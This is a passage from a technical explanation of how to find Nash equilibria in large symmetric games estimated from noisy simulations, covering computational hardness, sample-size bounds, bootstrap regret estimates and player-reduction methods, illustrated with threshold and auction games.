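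With P players and A strategies, adding one player multiplies the number of configurations by (P+A−1)/P, and adding one strategy multiplies it by (P+A−1)/A. For 100 players and three strategies, an extra player increases the number of configurations by 2%, while an extra strategy multiplies it by 34. Doubling the number of players roughly quadruples it.

Willis and colleagues compare six pairings of model and attitude in groups of up to 256. A full payoff table for the largest group would have 9.5 billion configurations and take up more than 450 GB, so the methods above could not solve that game on an ordinary graphics card. With four pairings, the table would have fewer than three million configurations and be easy to store.

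Memory is only part of the difficulty. A game with three players and 100 strategies has 5,050 opponent configurations, as many as one with 100 players and three strategies. Its payoff table is larger, with 100 payoffs per configuration instead of three, but still small. Searching it for an equilibrium is much harder, though, because a mixture has 99 free probabilities instead of two.

The number of possible mixtures grows quickly with the number of strategies. If every probability must be a multiple of 0.1, there are 66 mixtures with three strategies, 286 with four, 3,003 with six and about 43 trillion with 100. A hundred starting points therefore cover the possibilities well with three strategies but thinly with six. In Wiedenbeck and Brinkman's experience, any single run is much less likely to reach an equilibrium when there are many strategies, and methods guaranteed to find one become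 "hopelessly slow". Analysts can sometimes avoid this problem by looking for equilibria that use only a few of the available strategies.

Adding players, by contrast, leaves the set of possible mixtures unchanged. It may still make the search somewhat harder, because deviation payoffs can vary more sharply in a larger game. With two strategies and P players, the gain from switching is a polynomial of degree at most P−1 in the probability of cooperating, so it could cross zero as many as P−1 times, and each crossing is an equilibrium. Many games have far fewer crossings. The threshold game never has more than two, however many players take part.

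### Hardness in the worst case

In complexity theory, the main difficulty also comes from the number of strategies. Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, so the problem is to find one, and theorists measure how hard this is using a class of problems called PPAD. Its defining problem involves an enormous collection of one-way paths. A short program gives the previous and next point for any point on a path. Given the start of one path, the task is to find the end of any path or the start of another. Such a point must exist, but following the path to it could take exponentially many steps.

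*The Complexity of Nash Equilibria*, Constantinos Daskalakis's doctoral thesis, shows that computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in the class PPAD. This is true even for two-player games, according to *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007). The same paper shows how to convert a game with any fixed number of players into a two-player game in *polynomial time*, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the game's size. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for the problems in PPAD, and *Smooth Nash Equilibria* (2023) notes that none exists under standard cryptographic assumptions.

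Symmetry alone does not remove this difficulty. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) proves that finding an equilibrium that respects a given set of symmetries is also PPAD-complete. One reason is that any two-player game can be turned into a symmetric one. In a game between a buyer and a seller, for example, both players can choose a strategy for each role before a coin toss assigns the roles. The new game is symmetric, and any symmetric equilibrium of it contains an equilibrium of the original game. If each role has 20 strategies, each player in the new game has 400. A fast method for all symmetric games with many strategies would therefore also solve all two-player games quickly.

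Accepting approximate equilibria helps to a limited extent. In 2003, Lipton, Markakis and Mehta showed that every two-player game with N strategies per player and payoffs between 0 and 1 has an ε-approximate equilibrium in which each player randomises over on the order of (log N)/ε² strategies. An algorithm can find one by trying all the possibilities, in time N^O((log N)/ε²). This running time grows more slowly than an exponential function of N, but the algorithm is still useless in practice. With 100 strategies and ε = 0.1, the exponent is around 460 before constant factors.

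Probably no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Golowich (2026), in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to prove an almost matching lower bound when ε shrinks slowly as N grows. The proof assumes two conjectures about PPAD. One is that the path problem takes nearly exponential time. The other is the PCP conjecture for PPAD, and the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of results from an internal OpenAI model, includes a proof of it.

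This second conjecture resembles the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns the logic problem 3-SAT. Recent preprints from OpenAI and Anthropic present faster algorithms for 3-SAT as refutations of that hypothesis. But these algorithms don't appear to contradict the PPAD conjecture. As *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) points out, they lose their advantage if the number of variables grows by a logarithmic factor, and the PPAD conjecture allows for such factors.

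All these hardness results concern the worst games as the number of strategies grows, so they do not imply that any particular game with four or six strategies is hard. If the number of strategies is fixed, the conditions for a symmetric equilibrium are polynomial inequalities in a fixed number of unknowns, which general methods can solve to any desired accuracy in time polynomial in the number of players. Daskalakis's thesis gives a similar result for approximate equilibria of anonymous games, where players may have different payoff functions. The running-time bounds can still have very large exponents, so fast local search remains the practical choice.

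A *correlated equilibrium* is easier to compute. A mediator draws a profile at random and privately tells each player which strategy to use, and nobody gains by ignoring the advice. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, in *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games*, give polynomial-time algorithms for anonymous games and several other classes. In the threshold game with 64 players and b = 2, the mediator could pick 32 players at random and ask them to cooperate. This settles who cooperates and raises the average payoff from 1 to 2.5. The mediator must be able to communicate privately with every player, which the operator of a shared service might be able to do.

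### Solving a game without a payoff table

An analyst who has a formula for the payoffs can avoid building the payoff table. *Computing Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria in Compact Symmetric Games* (Ryan, Jiang and Leyton-Brown, 2010) studies equilibria in which no player randomises. A symmetric game with two strategies always has at least one such equilibrium.

Bisection finds an equilibrium of a two-strategy game. It orders the profiles by how many players use strategy 1 and compares two neighbouring profiles near the middle, with k and k+1 such players. If a player at the lower profile gains by switching to strategy 1, there must be an equilibrium at k+1 or above. Starting from k+1, players can keep making profitable switches one at a time, but they can never return to k because that switch would lower the player's payoff, so they must eventually stop at k+1 or above. If a player at the upper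 profile gains by switching away from strategy 1, there is an equilibrium at k or below. If neither gains, both halves contain one. Repeating the comparison within a half that contains an equilibrium finds one for a million players in about 20 comparisons. In the game with nine agents and two servers, three comparisons are enough to find the equilibrium with two agents on the smaller server.

This shortcut fails with three or more strategies. Ryan and colleagues prove that if an arbitrary formula can determine the payoffs, even deciding whether an equilibrium without randomisation exists is NP-complete. They also give an efficient algorithm for any fixed number of strategies if the payoffs are *piecewise linear*, meaning that the profiles fall into a moderate number of regions and payoffs follow a straight-line formula within each. The threshold game is an example, since a cooperator's payoff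 is 0 below the threshold and b at or above it. The running time depends on the number of digits in P rather than on P itself, so solving a game with a billion players takes little longer than solving one with a thousand.

These equilibria assign different strategies to identical players, so agents that can't communicate would again have to work out who plays which strategy. The method also requires a formula for the payoffs, whereas analysts who rely on simulation have to estimate payoffs one profile at a time.

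## How many simulations the payoffs need

Replicator dynamics and gradient descent both start from a finished payoff table. When the payoffs come from a simulator, each entry is an average over a limited number of runs, so it has some error. Making these errors small enough often takes far more computing than searching for an equilibrium.

### Noise and drift

Two runs of the same profile rarely give the same payoffs. In an auction, for example, the bidders value the goods differently each time. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists three sources of randomness in evaluations of AI agents: sampling inside the language model, the behaviour of outside services, and the scoring. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measures the effect by running six agents ten times each on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of programming tasks. An agent's success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage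 points depending on the run. Some variation remained even at temperature 0, which should in theory make a model's output deterministic.

Averaging over more runs reduces this kind of error. The typical error of an average shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of runs, so quadrupling the runs halves it.

Averaging does not help if the agents change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 endpoints, the addresses at which companies serve language models. The checks found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints over more than four months. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that an endpoint's configuration can drift while the model keeps the same name and version date.

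Suppose an analyst simulates the profiles with mostly cautious assistants in March and those with mostly greedy assistants in April, and the provider updates the model in between. More runs would make each average more precise, but the table would combine payoffs from two different games. Collecting more runs also leaves more time for something to change. Simulating the profiles in random order at least keeps an update from looking like a difference between strategies, and repeating one reference profile every few days can reveal the update. The calculations below assume that nothing changes, so that all runs of a profile are independent draws from the same distribution.

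### How payoff errors affect equilibria

Call the game with the simulator's exact expected payoffs the true game. An empirical game is a *uniform ε-approximation* of it if every payoff in the table is within ε of the true value. Call a mixture with regret of at most ε an *ε-equilibrium*. Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*, prove that for a uniform ε-approximation

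- every equilibrium of the true game is a 2ε-equilibrium of the empirical game, and
- every 2ε-equilibrium of the empirical game is a 4ε-equilibrium of the true game.

If no entry in the payoff table is off by more than ε, no deviation payoff is either, whatever the mixture, because deviation payoffs are weighted averages of the entries. Regret is the best deviation payoff minus the average one. At worst, one of these is ε too high and the other ε too low, so regret is off by at most 2ε. A true equilibrium has zero regret in the true game and therefore at most 2ε in the empirical one. A mixture with an empirical regret of 2ε could have a true regret of up to 4ε.

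An analyst should therefore search the empirical game with a tolerance of 2ε. If the search finds every candidate within that tolerance, the list contains every true equilibrium, and no candidate on it has a true regret above 4ε.

A search for exact equilibria can miss some, because small errors in the estimated payoffs can make them disappear. In the threshold game with 64 players, a threshold of 32 and b = 12, payoffs run from 0 to 13, but cooperating beats defecting by at most 0.2. Suppose the estimates were slightly more than 0.1 too low for every cooperator and too high by the same amount for every defector, an error of less than 1% of the payoff range. Defecting would then look better against every mixture, and both partly cooperative equilibria would vanish from the empirical game. But their empirical regret would be only about 0.1, so a search with a tolerance of 2ε would still find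 them.

### The cost of a full payoff table

Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of runs needed for a uniform approximation. If payoffs lie in a range of width c, the average of m independent runs is off by more than ε with probability of at most 2·exp(−2mε²/c²). For N payoffs, the probability that at least one is off by more than ε is at most N times as large. Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for m gives

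m ≥ c² · ln(2N/δ) / (2ε²).

An analyst studying a game with 100 players, four strategies and payoffs between 0 and 1 might want to be 95% sure that no estimated payoff is off by more than 0.05, so ε = δ = 0.05. There are 171,700 opponent configurations with four payoffs each, so N = 686,800. The logarithm is 17.13, and dividing it by 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 gives about 3,430 runs per profile. Each run provides an observation for every strategy in the profile, so the total is 3,430 times the 176,851 profiles, or about 600 million runs. At one second each, these would take a single processor about 19 years.

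The total number of runs is large mainly because there are so many profiles. A single payoff would need 738 runs, and getting all 686,800 right at once raises the number of runs per profile less than fivefold, because N appears only inside the logarithm.

Halving ε also quadruples the number of runs. With ε = 0.05, a mixture on the analyst's list could have a true regret of 0.2, a fifth of the payoff range. Reducing that maximum to 0.05 would take 16 times as many runs, or nearly ten billion.

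### Checking one mixture

An analyst who has a candidate mixture σ can test it without a payoff table. To estimate the deviation payoff u_a(σ), the analyst assigns strategy a to one player, draws a strategy from σ for each of the other 99, runs the simulation and records the one player's payoff. The expected value of that payoff is exactly u_a(σ), so the analyst doesn't need to sum over opponent configurations.

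With four strategies, only four deviation payoffs need estimating. Setting N = 4 in Hoeffding's formula gives about 1,015 runs per strategy, or 4,060 in total. As with the full table, each estimated payoff is within 0.05 of its true value, so the regret is within 0.1. The number of players doesn't enter the formula, although a run with more players may take longer. At one second per run, the check takes a little over an hour.

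The next table compares the two tasks for payoffs between 0 and 1 and ε = δ = 0.05.

| Players | Strategies | Profiles | Runs per profile | Runs for the full table | Runs to check one mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 286 | 2,090 | 600,000 | 4,060 |
| 100 | 2 | 101 | 1,800 | 182,000 | 1,750 |
| 100 | 3 | 5,151 | 2,660 | 13.7 million | 2,870 |
| 100 | 4 | 176,851 | 3,430 | 606 million | 4,060 |
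| 100 | 6 | 96.6 million | 4,760 | 460 billion | 6,580 |

Checking takes few simulations partly because most opponent configurations hardly ever occur. If each of the four strategies has probability 1/4, roughly 5,600 of the 171,700 configurations account for 95% of the probability. Sampling opponents from the mixture automatically puts most of the runs on those configurations.

*Bounding Regret in Empirical Games* (Jecmen, Sinha and colleagues, 2020) reduces the number of simulations further by deciding after each run what to simulate next. Its algorithm keeps a confidence interval for the gain from switching to each strategy. It picks the strategy whose gain could be the largest, then runs whichever simulation narrows that interval most. It stops once the interval is narrow enough. The algorithm only has to bound the largest gain, not identify the strategy that provides it, so it doesn't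 waste runs on separating two strategies that earn nearly the same.

Jecmen and colleagues tried this on equilibria other researchers had published for a stock-market simulator, and each test took about six hours. The simulator sometimes produced extreme payoffs, which would have made the range c enormous, so they treated payoffs above the 75th percentile as 1 and those below the 25th as 0. Their bounds limit the regret in these clipped payoffs but not in the original ones.

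Checking an equilibrium also requires new simulation runs. An exact equilibrium of an empirical game has zero regret in that game by construction, so the data used to find it cannot independently test it.

### Why finding an equilibrium costs more

A check shows whether one mixture is an equilibrium and, if it isn't, which strategies earn more. An analyst could use that information to take a step of replicator dynamics, then check the new mixture and repeat. A standard search takes 1,000 steps from each of 100 starting points. At 4,060 runs per step, it would need about 400 million runs, two-thirds as many as the full table. A hundred steps from one starting point would need only 406,000 runs, but they might not end at an equilibrium, and the analyst would learn little about other equilibria.

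Using fewer runs per step also makes the estimated regret too high on average, because the largest of several noisy payoffs tends to be an overestimate. Averaging many rough estimates doesn't correct this bias. *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization* (Gemp, 2023) constructs a measure of distance from equilibrium that avoids it. The search can then use stochastic gradient descent, which takes many small steps based on rough estimates and is also used to train neural networks.

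Finding an equilibrium can require a lot of data even when the payoffs are exact. Goldberg and Turchetta (2014), in *Query Complexity of Approximate Equilibria in Anonymous Games*, prove that an algorithm may have to look up every payoff to find an exact equilibrium of an anonymous game, even with two strategies. Approximate equilibria require fewer lookups. For n players and two strategies, their algorithm looks up on the order of n^1.5 of the 2n² payoffs, ignoring logarithmic factors, and finds a mixture for each player with regret on the order of n^(−1/4). For 100 players, n^(−1/4) is 0.32 before constant factors, so the guarantee is weak for groups of that size.

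Symmetric games with two strategies are an exception because they need few simulations. With 100 players, bisection finds an equilibrium in which no player randomises after about seven comparisons of neighbouring profiles, and the full payoff table takes only 182,000 runs. With more strategies, analysts need ways to reduce the noise or the number of profiles.

### Reducing the noise

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the payoffs. As *Regret Pruning for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games* (2022) explains, this amounts to assuming the largest possible variance, c²/4, as if each run gave either the best or the worst possible payoff. Bennett's inequality uses the actual variance. If v is the largest variance of any payoff in the table, it is enough to have

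m ≥ 2 · ln(2N/δ) · (c/(3ε) + v/ε²).

If no payoff in the 100-player example has a standard deviation above 0.1, then v = 0.01 and Bennett's formula gives about 365 runs per profile instead of 3,430, or roughly 65 million runs for the full table. At the largest possible variance, 0.25, it requires slightly more runs than Hoeffding's.

Analysts seldom know the variance in advance. *Improved Algorithms for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and Greenwald, 2020) presents algorithms that estimate it from the simulations themselves. For many kinds of game, these algorithms give the same guarantees as earlier work with far fewer samples.

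*Control variates* reduce the variance by correcting for luck. Wellman and colleagues applied them to a supply-chain tournament in which trading programs acted as computer manufacturers. One simulation took seven hours of processor time, and the results were noisy because consumer demand varied so much. The researchers estimated how payoffs depended on demand, then used the known average demand to adjust the payoffs from runs with unusually high or low demand. They report that this cut the number of simulations needed by up to 50%. A 50% cut requires a correlation of about 0.7 between demand and payoffs, because the adjustment removes a share of the variance equal to the squared correlation.

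Analysts can also reuse the same random conditions for every profile. *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games* (Cousins, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between the number of random conditions an analyst collects and the number of times they run the simulator. In an auction, learning what real bidders would pay may require costly market research, but the analyst can then simulate every profile with the same bidders. This saves data and makes comparisons between strategies fairer, but it doesn't reduce the number of runs, which are the main expense with language models.

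### Dropping profiles during sampling

*Progressive sampling* works in rounds, and after each round the analyst stops simulating profiles that no longer need it. One reason to drop a profile is that its payoffs are already accurate enough. Cousins and colleagues find that how much simulation this rule saves depends heavily on how the variance is spread across the table. If only a few payoffs are very noisy, the analyst can drop most profiles early.

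Another reason to stop simulating a profile is that it almost certainly has high regret. This rule is safe when looking for equilibria without randomisation, but it requires care when players randomise. In the game with nine agents and two servers, the profile with all nine on the larger server has a regret of 1/3, so an analyst would soon drop it. But in the symmetric equilibrium, all nine agents end up on the larger server about 15% of the time, so its payoffs still affect the deviation payoffs.

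### Searching small sets of strategies

Many equilibria use only a few of the strategies, and testing such an equilibrium requires only a small part of the table. Suppose a mixture uses two strategies out of four. The analyst needs the profiles in which all 100 players use those two strategies, and the profiles in which one player switches to another strategy while the other 99 keep using those two. That is 101 + 2 × 100 = 301 profiles instead of 176,851. At the same accuracy as before, they take about 580,000 runs. Covering all six pairs of strategies takes around four million runs, less than 1% of the number needed for the full table.

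Wellman and colleagues describe a search built on this idea:

1. Simulate all profiles of a small set of strategies and find the equilibria of that smaller game.
2. For each equilibrium, simulate the profiles in which one player switches to a strategy outside the set.
3. If no outside strategy earns more, the candidate is an equilibrium of the whole empirical game.
4. Otherwise, add the most profitable outside strategy to the ones the candidate uses, and repeat.

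In step 2, an analyst can draw opponents from the candidate mixture instead of simulating every profile. This takes only about a thousand runs per outside strategy.

The search can run into a cycle. Suppose a game has three players and strategies A, B and C, and the analyst has simulated every profile except the one in which each player uses a different strategy. When only A and B are available, everyone uses A in equilibrium, but a player would gain by switching to C. When only A and C are available, everyone uses C, but a player would gain by switching to B. When only B and C are available, everyone uses B, but a player would gain by switching to A. The true equilibrium mixes all three strategies, and the analyst can find it only by simulating the missing profile. In the worst case, the search simulates the whole table. It may also stop after confirming one equilibrium and miss others.

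### Sampling the payoffs that matter

A uniform guarantee requires the same accuracy for every payoff, including those that barely affect the equilibrium. *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) reports a similar problem in games with many stages. Under its stopping rule, sampling continues until the least certain quantity is estimated accurately enough, even when most of the others already are.

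Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, develop an alternative for games between a network's attacker and its defender. They prove that a player's regret depends on payoff errors only in proportion to how often the opponent uses the strategy in question. If the defender has n_D strategies and uses s_D of them in equilibrium, and the attacker has n_A and uses s_A, then only

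n_D · s_A + n_A · s_D − s_D · s_A

payoff entries affect either player's regret. With 21 strategies each, of which each player uses two, that is 80 entries out of 441. If each uses twelve, it is 360, and there is little to save.

Their method simulates the entries that seem most likely to affect the equilibrium and uses a trained model to predict the others. They tested it in a setting where both players keep adding strategies, simulating up to 5% of the table each time. In one synthetic game, the final regret averaged 0.024 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.036 for simulating the full table. The difference was not statistically significant, but the full table took three times as many simulations. In the other game, which had twelve strategies per player in equilibrium, simulating the full table did better, with a regret of 0.045 against 0.082 for their method.

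Progressive sampling failed at these budgets because it needed 294 samples per payoff before it could drop any. Even with enough simulations to cover the whole table 100 times, one version dropped only 0.5% of the payoffs in the first game and 6.1% in the second. Progressive sampling's guarantees are therefore of little use to an analyst who can run only a few simulations per profile.

These tests all involve two players, and most other recent theory on learning equilibria from noisy payoffs covers only two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (2025) discusses how many samples are needed to identify an equilibrium without randomisation in such games. The smallest possible number grows with the sum of 1/Δ² over the other strategies, where Δ is what a player would lose by switching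 to that strategy, so near-ties need the most samples. *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2026) analyses a method that repeatedly draws a plausible game given the data so far and plays its equilibrium. The total that the players could have gained by deviating grows with the square root of the number of rounds, or only logarithmically if the equilibrium involves no randomisation.

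### False equilibria and the bootstrap

When payoffs are nearly tied, as in the three-bidder auction, noise can also create equilibria that do not exist in the true game. Wellman and colleagues looked at how often this happens in 100 random auction games with 27 profiles each, using a tolerance that depended on the number of samples. They found many false equilibria with 100 samples per profile, and these gradually disappeared as the number rose to 1,000 samples per profile.

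An analyst therefore needs to know how much regret a reported equilibrium might have in the true game. Guarantees like Hoeffding's hold for every possible distribution of payoffs, so they are often far too pessimistic about a particular game. Wiedenbeck, Cassell and Wellman, in *Bootstrap Statistics for Empirical Games*, instead use the *bootstrap*, a general statistical method that treats the collected data as a stand-in for all the data one might have collected. If there are 20 runs of each profile, the analyst draws 20 at random from those 20 for each profile, allowing repeats, and averages them to get a new payoff table. The analyst then calculates the regret of the reported equilibrium in this table, and repeats the procedure many times without running any new simulations. The 95th percentile of these regrets serves as an upper bound on the true regret.

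Wellman and colleagues give an example with two bidders, two goods and two bidding strategies, which is simple enough to calculate the true payoffs exactly. From 20 samples per profile, they estimate an equilibrium in which each bidder uses the lower bid with probability 0.35. Bennett's inequality guarantees only that the payoffs are within 5.63 of their true values, which allows a regret of up to 11.3. The bootstrap, with 50 resampled games, gives an upper bound of 0.72 on the regret, while the true regret is 0.01.

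Wiedenbeck and colleagues tested the reliability of such bounds on thousands of random games, adding noise to the known payoffs, and on data from a simulator of credit networks. A correct 95% bound should exceed the true regret 95% of the time. In their tabulated results for 10 and 100 samples, the bounds did so between 92.4% and 99.7% of the time. With only about five samples per profile, they did so around 90% of the time.

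An analyst can also use the bootstrap to decide when to stop simulating. A common rule is to stop once additional runs no longer change the equilibrium. In very noisy random games with payoffs from 0 to 100, this rule used an average of 79 runs per profile, and the resulting equilibria had an average regret of 2.64. Stopping once the bootstrap bound fell below 0.5 took 94 runs and reduced the average regret to 0.93. The median regret was close to zero, so the average reflects a minority of equilibria with high regret. Wiedenbeck and colleagues advise collecting extra data when payoffs are this noisy.

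Rare events are a more serious problem for the bootstrap. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* warns that it can be too optimistic when payoffs are skewed or contain outliers. Suppose heavy use crashes a shared service in one run out of 1,000, greatly reducing every user's payoff. A sample of 20 runs has a 98% chance of containing no crash, and then none of the resampled tables will contain one either. Hoeffding's bound remains valid, but only if the analyst knew that a crash was possible and included the resulting payoffs in the payoff range.

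## Approximating a large population with fewer simulations

Many of the 176,851 profiles in a game with 100 players and four strategies are nearly the same. For example, an assistant's payoff on a shared service will hardly change if 41 of the other 99 are heavy users instead of 40. Analysts can therefore simulate a small selection of profiles and use it to approximate the rest. They either replace the game with one that has fewer players or fit a model to the payoffs they have measured. Each run still involves all 100 players, but far fewer runs are needed.

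### Three player reductions

In a player reduction, the analyst solves a game with p players, where p is much smaller than P, and takes its payoffs from selected profiles of the full game. A player in the small game faces a configuration k of p−1 opponents. Each type of reduction has its own rule for turning k into a configuration of P−1 opponents.

*Hierarchical reduction* treats each player in the small game as a block of P/p players who always choose alike. A player who uses strategy a therefore brings along P/p − 1 others:

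reduced payoff to a against k = v_a( (P/p) · k, plus P/p − 1 more opponents on a ).

Schvartzman and Wellman used this method in 2009 to compare 14 trading strategies among 16 agents. Reducing the game to four players left 2,380 profiles instead of 68 million.

This reduction can remove equilibria or add false ones, because a whole block switches at once, whereas an equilibrium of the full game depends on what one player could gain alone. Take the threshold game, in which everyone receives b if at least T players cooperate and each defector also keeps 1. Suppose b is above 1 and 100 players are reduced to four, each representing a block of 25. If T = 20, universal defection is an equilibrium of the full game because no single player gains by cooperating. It is not an equilibrium of the reduced game, because one block can reach the threshold by itself. If T = 80, universal cooperation is not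 an equilibrium of the full game, because a single player can defect and keep 1 without losing b. It becomes an equilibrium in the reduced game, because if a block defects, only 75 cooperators remain and everyone loses b.

*Twins reduction*, which comes from Ficici, Parkes and Pfeffer (2008), in *Learning and Solving Many-Player Games through a Cluster-Based Representation*, avoids this problem. The small game has two players, and each treats the other as standing for everyone else:

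reduced payoff to a against an opponent on j = v_a( P−1 opponents on j ).

When a player switches strategy, the others no longer switch with it. However, the small game never includes a profile with more than two strategies, so it is a very coarse approximation of the full game.

*Deviation-preserving reduction* extends this idea to more players. Wiedenbeck and Wellman (2012), in *Scaling Simulation-Based Game Analysis through Deviation-Preserving Reduction*, let each player control one player of the full game while each opponent stands for a block of (P−1)/(p−1):

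reduced payoff to a against k = v_a( (P−1)/(p−1) · k ).

The player considering a switch is not in any block, so all P−1 opponents keep their current strategies. With p = 2, this method is the twins reduction.

Both methods are exact for equilibria in which everyone uses the same strategy. If all players use strategy a, testing for equilibrium in either the reduced or the full game means comparing v_a with v_b against P−1 opponents on a, for every alternative b. Such a profile is therefore an equilibrium of one game exactly when it is an equilibrium of the other. For mixtures of strategies, the reduced game only approximates the full game.

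### Reducing 100 players to four

When a deviation-preserving reduction turns 100 players into four, each of a player's three opponents stands for 99/3 = 33 players. Suppose the player and two opponents use strategy 1, and the third opponent uses strategy 2. To find the player's payoff, the analyst simulates the full game with 67 players on strategy 1 and 33 on strategy 2, and records the payoff to strategy 1.

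With four strategies, three opponents can form C(6, 3) = 20 configurations. The analyst needs each strategy's payoff against each configuration, and each payoff comes from a different full-size profile, so the analyst must simulate 4 × 20 = 80 profiles. The twins reduction needs 16, and a four-player hierarchical reduction needs 35. Wiedenbeck and Wellman also describe a variant that reuses profiles differing by a single player, which needs 60 profiles here.

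For the same accuracy and confidence as before, Hoeffding's formula gives about 1,615 runs for each of the 80 profiles, or 129,000 in total. At one second per run, these take a day and a half instead of 19 years. The guarantee applies only to the payoffs in the reduced game and does not limit the error from replacing 99 opponents with three.

That error arises because the opponents' counts vary more in the reduced game than in the full game. If every player uses each of the four strategies with probability 1/4, an average of 24.75 opponents use strategy 1 in either game. In the full game, the standard deviation is 4.3, so the number is usually between 20 and 30. In the reduced game, the number can only be 0, 33, 66 or 99, and the standard deviation is 24.75. In general, blocks of m players multiply the standard deviation by √m. If payoffs change linearly with the counts, the reduction is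 still exact, because expected payoffs then depend only on the average counts. The more sharply payoffs curve or jump, the larger the error can be.

### How well reduced games have worked

To measure the error, Wiedenbeck and Wellman needed full games small enough to solve. Most of their tests used 12 players and six strategies, which give 6,188 profiles. They created 250 instances of each of three kinds of game. In *congestion games*, players choose among facilities that become less valuable as more players use them. In *local-effect games*, the payoff to a strategy depends on how many players use that strategy or one of its neighbours. The third kind came from a simulator of credit networks, in which agents extend credit so they can trade with one another but may lose money if a borrower defaults.

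They solved each reduced game with replicator dynamics and calculated the solution's regret in the full game. At every size they tried, deviation-preserving reduction had lower regret than the closest hierarchical reduction that used at least as many profiles. Nearly all these differences were statistically significant. The same was true in congestion games with 100 players and two strategies.

The next table shows how far the equilibrium of the reduced game was from that of the full game. Zero means the two mixtures are identical, and the largest possible distance is 1.41.

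| Kind of game | Hierarchical, 4 players (126 profiles) | Deviation-preserving, 3 players (126 profiles) | Hierarchical, 6 players (462 profiles) | Deviation-preserving, 4 players (336 profiles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion | 0.117 | 0.039 | 0.099 | 0.022 |
| Local-effect | 0.117 | 0.064 | 0.088 | 0.037 |
| Credit network | 0.860 | 0.690 | 0.467 | 0.640 |

In the congestion and local-effect games, deviation-preserving reduction came much closer than hierarchical reduction with the same number of profiles or fewer. In the credit networks, neither method came close, and the six-player hierarchical reduction came closest. The credit networks were the only games that came from a simulator, so this result is a reason for caution. Deviation-preserving reduction still had lower regret there. This is possible because two very different mixtures can both be approximate equilibria.

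Very small reduced games can also make strategies look worse than they are. A strategy is *dominated* if some alternative is at least as good whatever the other players do. No strategy was dominated in the full credit-network games, but many appeared to be in the twins reduction. This problem almost disappeared when the reduced game had four players.

In *Understanding Financial Market Behavior through Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, Brinkman (2018) applied deviation-preserving reduction to simulated financial markets with 6, 36, 66 and 216 agents. Each game was reduced to six players, so each opponent in the reduced version of the largest market represented 43 agents. Brinkman compared 13 trading strategies, mostly a few at a time. With three strategies, the largest market has 23,653 profiles, and the reduction needs 63 of them. Brinkman simulated each profile 10,000 times.

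An analyst who had simulated only a small market would have reached the wrong conclusion about a large one. The study tested whether markets lose value when traders hold out for better prices than they would accept. In one version with six agents, the equilibrium achieved 61% of the possible gains from trade, compared with 74% when everyone bid truthfully. With 216 agents, the equilibria achieved 81% to 82%, compared with 77% for truthful bidding.

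Brinkman then returned to the full-size markets, drew opponents from each equilibrium and used the bootstrap to calculate a 95% upper bound on regret. For the 216-agent markets, these bounds ranged from 7 to 44. By comparison, the private values that gave agents a reason to trade had a standard deviation of about 2,236. Where there were both mixed and single-strategy equilibria, their bounds were similar. The reduction handles single-strategy equilibria exactly, so Brinkman took this as evidence that it added little regret. The test covers only the equilibria found in the reduced games, so it cannot show whether the reduction missed others.

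### A game in which the reduction fails

Wellman and colleagues note that a player reduction can be arbitrarily inaccurate in the worst case. The threshold game with 100 players, a threshold of 50 and b = 20 is an example. A player decides the outcome only if exactly 49 of the other 99 cooperate. The four-player deviation-preserving reduction includes only cases with 0, 33, 66 or 99 cooperating opponents, so no player is ever decisive in the reduced game. Defecting always gains exactly 1 there, and universal defection is the only equilibrium, however large b is.

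In the full game, the chance of being decisive reaches 0.08 when each opponent cooperates with a probability just below one half. At that point, cooperating earns 20 × 0.08 − 1 = 0.6 more than defecting. The game therefore has two additional symmetric equilibria, with cooperation probabilities of about 0.45 and 0.54. In the second, which is better for the players, the group reaches its threshold about five times in six and each player earns about 17, compared with 1 under universal defection.

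Checking the candidate by sampling opponents from it does not expose the mistake, because universal defection is an equilibrium and passes the check. The other two equilibria never become candidates. A larger reduced game doesn't help either. If all blocks are the same size, their size must divide 99, so the options are 3, 9, 11, 33 and 99. None of these divides 49. Reduced games with 34, 12, 10, four and two players therefore all give the same wrong answer, and an analyst could easily mistake their agreement for confirmation.

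A different threshold can reverse the error. If T = 34, a player is decisive when 33 opponents cooperate, which happens in the reduced game when exactly one of the three blocks cooperates. The chance of this can be as high as 0.44 in the reduced game, but it is never above 0.085 in the full game. The reduced game therefore has equilibria with some cooperation whenever b is at least 2.25, while the full game requires b to be at least about 11.8.

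Hierarchical reduction makes a similar error at the original threshold of 50. Two blocks of 25 exactly reach it, so the reduced game is the four-player threshold game with T = 2. With b = 20, this game has an equilibrium in which players cooperate with probability 0.86. In the full game, a player facing that mixture is almost never decisive and gains almost 1 by defecting instead of cooperating. Sampling would reveal the error, because the candidate's regret is about 0.86.

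With only two strategies, the analyst can avoid the problem by simulating all 101 profiles. With more strategies, it helps to know in advance where a service might fail abruptly, and to simulate extra profiles on both sides of that point.

### Fitting payoffs to a sample of profiles

Player reductions leave some of the simulation data unused. Each simulated profile provides a payoff for every strategy played in it, but a deviation-preserving reduction uses only one of those payoffs. It also requires the analyst to simulate specific profiles. Regression can use all the payoffs from any set of profiles.

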